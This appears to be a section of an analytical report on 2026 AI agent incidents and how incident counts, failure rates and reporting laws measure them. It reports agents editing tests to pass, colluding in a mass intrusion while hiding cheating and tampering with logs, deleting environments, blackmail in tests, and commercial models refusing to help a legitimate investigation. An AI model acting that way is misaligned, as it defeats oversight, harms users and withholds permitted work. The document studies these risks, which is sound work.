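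In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra, one of the outside investigators, considers the intrusion far more severe than any misalignment incident (a case of an AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) publicly documented before it. Six months earlier, a typical case involved one agent editing a test so that it would pass. In the July intrusion, more than a thousand agents worked together for days, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

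Cotra writes that, compared with those earlier cases, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. This is a subjective impression, and it relies on a forecast that agents will probably be able to secretly run themselves inside an AI company within about six months. The comparison with earlier cheating is much better supported.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* and Cotra address partly different questions. The essay compares incidents by what the AI could do and how much harm followed, and by those standards the Mexican breach looks at least as serious as the July intrusion. Cotra compares what the agents were trying to do. Claude's work in Mexico served the hackers' purposes, so the breach is strong evidence about people misusing AI but weak evidence about agents acting against everyone's wishes. The July intrusion was a better warning of that second danger, so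 officials who worried about it were responding to evidence as well as a well-told story.

The essay concedes in a note that OpenAI's agents had found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw. It calls this "a uniquely serious cyber capability" and a possible reason why officials singled out OpenAI. By contrast, Dragos and Sysdig both found that the attackers they studied had relied on well-known techniques.

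I think presentation accounts for much of the neglect of the Mexican breach, where the harm was large and the evidence unusually good. It explains the official response to the July intrusion less well, because that accident was a different kind of danger as well as a better story.

### Why so few cases cannot settle it

The second table has five yes-or-no explanations, which could combine in 32 ways, but only five columns, two of which describe the same incident. With so few combinations represented, many theories will fit. The table is consistent with the theory that only accidents matter, and also with the theory that an incident needs both a famous announcer and a cooperative victim.

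*What Makes a Warning Shot?* adds to the problem by picking incidents that its author thinks deserved more attention. It leaves out minor incidents that famous companies announced with equal care and the public ignored, which would be evidence against its theory. It also doesn't count articles or broadcasts, so its description of the Mexican breach as "wildly under-reported" remains a judgment.

A fairer test of what drives coverage would use a longer list of incidents. METR has documented 44 in which leading developers' agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Security specialists could rate each one for harm and novelty without seeing how much coverage it got, and researchers could then check whether coverage followed those ratings or the fame of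 whoever announced the incident. Even 44 cases might be too few to separate the two, because famous companies also build the most capable agents.

### What neglect costs

Defenders can lose time when an incident stays obscure. The Monterrey attack took place in January 2026, and Dragos published its report on 6 May. WaterISAC passed the warning to the water industry the next day in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026). Discovering and analysing the attack probably caused most of the delay, and specialists acted quickly once they had the facts.

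Senators heard about the attack almost five months later, at a hearing dominated by the Hugging Face intrusion. Liu reports that Kurt Gaudette of Dragos asked them for updated laws on sharing information about cyberattacks and a clearer federal contact for utilities to call during one. Public attention to one incident can therefore bring attention to another, but water utilities should not have to wait for lawmakers' attention until an unrelated company loses control of its agents.

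A government that dismisses a breach can also harm the victims, because they then have less reason to check whether somebody is using their identities. Gambit's chief strategy officer suggested that the hackers in Mexico may have wanted to create fraudulent identities.

Attacks have continued. Sysdig published a second report on JadePuffer, which had begun using ransomware built to destroy AI models. In October 2026, Tribuna's *Una red vinculada a México usó Claude y Grok en ciberataques* (2026) relayed findings from the security company Straiker that a group called CyberCartel had attacked more than 400 Latin American banks with a system that used Claude and Grok, a model from xAI. The lack of attention to earlier incidents may not have caused these attacks, since determined criminals might have carried them out anyway.

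A quiet response to some of these incidents was reasonable. The security company Expel titled its response to JadePuffer *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026). The basic defences against it, such as fixing known flaws and keeping databases off the open internet, would be sensible even without AI. But Clark argues that agents make it almost free to try every old weakness on every exposed system. If so, organisations that could once hope to be overlooked now risk much more by delaying those defences.

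When serious incidents are neglected, legislators can also write laws for the wrong danger. For example, companies probably would not have to report the Mexican breach under the AI Kill Switch Act, however many records the hackers took. Nobody is known to have died, Claude did not escape anyone's control, and the bill counts deaths and damage only when they result from conduct nobody intended. A law written with that breach in mind might set standards for how quickly AI companies must detect criminal customers and require them to warn the victims.

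When Hugging Face tried to analyse the famous attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to use GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, on its own computers. This received little attention, although SANS Internet Storm Center called it perhaps "the most quietly important detail" in Hugging Face's disclosure. Hospitals and banks could face the same problem in an emergency, and a kill switch would not solve it.

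*What Makes a Warning Shot?* recommends building systems that bring important incidents to officials' attention and explain them compellingly. That would help with cases like the Mexican breach, but whoever ran such a system would be an availability entrepreneur in Kuran and Sunstein's sense, tempted to choose the most frightening examples. METR's proposal is less open to this problem because AI companies would track all incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. Incidents would then get scrutiny based on their severity rather than their publicity. But METR is concerned with agents that misbehave. Unless companies also track crimes in which an agent does what its user wants, a breach like the one in Mexico could still go uninvestigated.

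## What incident counts say about how often AI agents fail

Individual incidents, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, reveal little about how often agents do such things, because frequency is a rate. Public databases of AI incidents record many failures, but most of their entries come from the news, so journalists have largely chosen which failures are counted.

### How cases get into the databases

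Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which covers both alleged harms and near misses. Several reports often describe the same incident. In October 2025 the database held about 5,300 reports of 1,200 incidents, according to Abraham and colleagues. The database's staff acknowledge that news outlets' political biases and sense of what interests readers could affect which incidents those outlets report.

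Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, wrote that reports of incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. That growth depends partly on how the database's editors spend their time. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, some of which the editors found by working through older news stories. An analyst who plotted new entries by month could therefore mistake extra work by the editors for a rise in AI failures.

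The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor relies on software. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. About 1,000 events a day involve AI. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to any harm. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, where AI led to actual harm, as hazards, where it plausibly could, or as neither. The models then label the individual articles about each event, and the event gets the most common label. The OECD puts the resulting number of incidents and hazards at around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

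This method counts news events rather than failures. In March 2026 the monitor gained a single entry, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), for press coverage of a study that had found nearly 700 cases. It could also count one failure twice, because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. A later step is meant to merge duplicates, but a story that journalists revive months later, as they did with Replit's deleted database, could still count twice. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries, which makes long-term comparisons less reliable.

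The OECD monitor listed about 18,700 incidents and hazards in 2026, more than eleven times the 1,618 in the AI Incident Database by the end of July. Since both rely on the news, most of that gap must come from their definitions and methods. Neither total separates agents from other AI systems. For example, one OECD entry is about students using smart glasses to cheat on the SAT, an American university entrance exam.

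### More reports, but of how many uses?

The OECD says AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. In a talk, the OECD team behind its incident monitor instead called the share stable. Either way, the share compares incidents with other AI news rather than with how much people use AI. If companies announce twice as many products and journalists cover them all, the share falls even if no agent has become safer.

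*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining share, some are losing it and others come and go. These shares can also mislead about particular dangers, because a theme can lose share while reports of it increase. If reports of cyberattacks rise from 20 to 40 a month while all reports rise from 100 to 400, the share of cyberattacks falls from 20% to 10%.

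In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain that raw counts are hard to interpret because the number of reports is the product of how much people use AI, how often it does harm per use, and what share of that harm gets reported. The table shows what a 3.5-fold rise in monthly reports over a few years would imply about failures per use if use rose tenfold over the same period.

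| Share of failures that get reported | Calculation | Change in failures per use |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 3.5 ÷ (10 × 2) = 0.175 | Down about 83% |
| Stays the same | 3.5 ÷ 10 = 0.35 | Down 65% |
| Halves | 3.5 ÷ (10 × 0.5) = 0.7 | Down 30% |
| Falls to a quarter | 3.5 ÷ (10 × 0.25) = 1.4 | Up 40% |

Nobody can tell whether AI became safer or more dangerous per use without knowing how the share of incidents that get reported changed. That share could fall if journalists lose interest in stories about deleted databases, or rise if a famous incident prompts companies to search their records.

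Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate trends in use and harm per use separately. If both are rising, they call the problem "escalating" and recommend an urgent response. If use is rising but harm per use is falling, they call it "mitigating", since existing safeguards may be working. When experts' plausible estimates differ by more than a factor of 100, they don't classify the problem.

Their example shows how poorly a count of entries can track harm. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. But some of the 2025 entries covered many conversations at once, so the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to at least 10,014, and perhaps to 110,025. That increase doesn't show that chatbots became thousands of times more dangerous,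 because one of the entries was based on figures that OpenAI had released about its users.

The unit of counting is just as unclear with agents. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) ask when one incident ends and another begins, and whether the same failure in many deployments should count once or many times. The Hugging Face intrusion could be counted as one incident, 700 attacking agents or about 17,600 actions.

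### What a clean record can prove

A company may answer a frightening story by saying that its own agent has never done such a thing. That is stronger evidence the more times people have run the agent. If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of its tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance of *n* tasks with no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It means that after *n* tasks without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

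An agent that completes 1,000 tasks without failing could still have a failure rate of 0.3%. If customers ran it a million times a day, it could fail 3,000 times daily. In Anthropic's main blackmail test, Llama 4 Maverick blackmailed nobody in 100 runs, which is compatible with a rate of up to 3% in that scenario. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

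The rule also requires that the trials be independent and resemble future runs. A record from last month's model may be a poor guide to this month's, and runs in which agents influence one another, as they did on OpenAI's message board, are not independent.

### Counting schemers on X

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried to avoid relying on journalists' choice of incidents by counting cases that AI users post themselves. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, and the UK's AI Security Institute funded the study. They counted scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's developers or users do not share, and related behaviour, such as disobeying an instruction without hiding it.

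The count began with 3.39 million posts on X, from October 2025 to March 2026, that mentioned AI together with misbehaviour or a shocked reaction. Each post also had to include an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for how strongly they showed scheming or similar behaviour in real use. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or higher, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

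The monthly number rose from 65 at the start to 319 at the end, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI rose 1.3-fold, so a general rise in complaints cannot explain the whole increase. Greater use of agents might explain it, as developers released several models built for agent work during those months, along with OpenClaw, a popular free system for running agents. If people ran agents five times as often, the failure rate was roughly flat. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that they lack "denominator data" and cannot say whether models became more inclined to scheme.

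The evidence behind many of the 698 incidents is also thin. A total of 516 scored 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. If Claude scored every post one point too generously, only 182 incidents would still qualify. One incident, in which an agent published an attack on a matplotlib maintainer, scored 8, and none scored 9.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Claude agreed with their consensus slightly better than they had agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but the researchers had picked the posts to include examples of each behaviour, and genuine cases were extremely rare in the full set. If Claude wrongly passed one in 400 of the irrelevant posts, those errors would account for about half of the 895. Even if Claude had made no errors on the 52 posts, its true error rate could still be nearly 6%, by the rule of three.

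Most of the harm was small or easy to reverse, but an agent at Amazon's cloud business caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and rebuilding an environment. Another agent sent about $270,000 worth of crypto tokens to a stranger who had asked for a small sum. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that misunderstanding may explain such cases better than a hidden aim, so their count may include cases that weren't scheming. They also think the true number of incidents is higher than their count, because many professionals can't share transcripts and many users don't post on X.

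How much incidents appear to have risen depends on the month used for comparison. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) later reported that the centre recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up 94% from 158 in June. Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the intrusion in July, and many people were presumably watching their agents more closely that month. But the centre had counted 319 incidents in the month to 12 March, so if it used comparable methods throughout, the July rise only returned the count to about its level in the spring.

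### Finding the right number to divide by

AI companies hold records that outsiders lack, so they can at least say how many runs they searched. Anthropic found three intrusions in its first search of about 141,000 test transcripts, or about one per 47,000. That rate covers every transcript searched, but Claude could break into a real company only in tests that somebody had left connected to the internet. If, say, 1,000 of the transcripts came from connected tests, the rate among those was three per 1,000. The rate in ordinary use, where tasks and safeguards differ, could be much lower or higher than either.

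The tens of thousands of episodes that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described as a flood are hard to interpret without the number of runs. Thirty thousand episodes would be one in every 10,000 runs if there were 300 million runs, but one in a million if there were 30 billion.

Percentages of incidents don't measure how often agents fail either. In METR's catalogue of 44 cases, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 (57%) involved both an agent knowingly exceeding its task and an agent deceiving someone. The catalogue includes only cases where an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, so 57% is not an estimate of how many agents, or even how many failing agents, behave this way.

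### Borrowing from disease surveillance

Public-health officials rarely see every case of a disease and often have to act before they know how many people have it. Abraham and colleagues adapt public-health methods to AI. They correct incident counts for reporting delays, divide them by a measure of use, and adjust for media attention. They then place each kind of incident in one of six phases, and officials can match each phase to a response such as closer monitoring or compulsory audits.

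| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded a case, though some may have happened |
| Rare occurrence | Cases appear now and then, at a very low rate per use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incident rates grow faster than deployment, without effective controls |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Cases continue at a steady, high rate per use |
| Endemic, mitigated | Controls have lowered the rate and the severity |
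| Rare, mitigated | Cases are infrequent and mild, although some risk remains |

They tested the approach on driverless cars, where the AI Incident Database's monthly counts barely match California's official collision reports. Applying the same rules to both records gave the same phase in only 15% of months, compared with about 10% by chance. The database contained no incidents for more than half of the months, yet test cars had at least one collision in each of those months. The number of incidents in the database was flat, while the rate per mile driven seemed to fall, although the fall could have been due to chance.

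Abraham and colleagues conclude that software cannot assign the phases by itself and that expert panels should assign them, using the counts as one input. They show that someone who knows the industry can recover important changes from the news, such as Cruise's expansion and sudden exit. This is plausible, but they had already analysed the official record, so it wasn't a blind test. A panel judging a new kind of agent would have no such record.

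The labels also require judgment. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), the researchers estimated use from the popularity of free software tools and found that risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. Under their full set of rules, the current phase was "endemic, mitigated", but they chose "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure reduced the risk at a structural level. Their choice is defensible, but an official who read only the label might not realise that the rules had produced a more reassuring one.

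Such declarations can spread the way stories about single incidents do. The AI Incident Database stated in a blog post that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues report that four days later a similar claim appeared in a *Guardian* headline, attributed to a "study". Readers may well trust a confident phrase from a database more than an anecdote, even when both come from much the same news stories.

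### What the reporting laws would reveal

Compulsory reporting would reduce dependence on journalists, but the main AI laws cover few of the failures in the news. Sidhu and colleagues compare how these laws define an incident. The European Union's AI Act covers incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. It doesn't cover near misses. Companies have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. Mengesha and colleagues add that the reports go to different authorities and that the Act doesn't require anyone to combine or publish them.

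California's law, SB 53, requires a developer of the most advanced models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

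In California's definition, only the deception item clearly covers an event before anyone is harmed, and it excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it. Developers must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, whose reporting rules apply from 2027, adopts California's definition. An earlier version of the act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

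Very little of what has alarmed people about agents would meet these definitions. Lemkin's deleted database would almost certainly not count under either state's law. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so it would not qualify as a loss of control. It might qualify as deception, because the agents tried to hide their cheating and OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking. But somebody would have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which OpenAI could dispute.

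According to Mengesha and colleagues, the two state laws apply only to a handful of developers and don't require public disclosure. Officials would therefore learn about a few serious cases that voters might never hear about. A year without reports would mean only that the companies had recognised no incident that serious. Even with a complete list, officials couldn't calculate a failure rate unless they also knew how much people had used each system.

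California's rules for testing self-driving cars offer a better model. Companies must report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, or face penalties. A similar rule for agents could require developers to report how many tasks their agents ran with the power to delete data or spend money, and how often the agents did either without approval. Companies would object that such figures reveal commercial secrets, and tasks vary far more than miles do. Rough figures for a few well-defined failures would still be much more informative than the current counts.

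Developers can also report only what they notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for reporting that is independent of developers, partly because many agents run on open models that anyone can download. The developer of such a model may have no record of what it does on somebody else's computer. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that open models could power a worm, a program that copies itself between computers. Their worm adapted its strategy as it spread.

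### The failure that has not happened yet

People who fear an AI catastrophe can object that incident rates only measure failures that have already happened. Agents have never permanently escaped human control, and the rate at which they delete databases doesn't tell us how likely such an escape is. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also found no catastrophic case, but they warn against treating current harms as "a stable baseline", because the damage depends on what people let agents control. An agent that ignores one instruction in 10,000 is a nuisance when it edits a website but could kill people if it ran a power grid.

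The rule of three supports this objection. If agents had completed a billion tasks without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be three per billion. At that rate, ten billion tasks the next year could bring 30 catastrophes, even if the agents and their tasks stayed the same. A billion-task record would therefore be excellent evidence of how often agents delete files, but very weak evidence of how often they cause catastrophes.

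Three per billion is only an upper limit, and the true rate might be zero, so the lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't justify any particular estimate of the danger. Anyone who predicts an unprecedented disaster needs to explain how it would happen so that others can check the steps, some of which researchers can measure. Suppose a disaster requires an agent to attempt something harmful, break out of its containment and avoid detection, and each has a one in 100 chance. If these are independent, the combined chance is one in a million. If any agent able to break out can also defeat the monitors, the chance is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. The Hugging Face intrusion is a reason to worry about the second case, since the agents involved both broke out and interfered with logs.

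Near misses can provide evidence about these steps before anyone is hurt. The 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse reactor revealed more about the danger of a meltdown than years of safe operation had. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries track near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

Counts of minor failures are a useful warning of major ones only if the two share causes, which they may not. Many agents that delete files have probably just misunderstood what their users wanted. More capable models should make fewer such mistakes, but they may also become better at deceiving their supervisors, so the total number of incidents could fall while the danger grows. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest tracking what proportion of incidents look strategic rather than mistaken. That proportion would be more useful than the total for judging the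 risk of a catastrophe, but it would still miss any deception that users didn't notice and so didn't post about.
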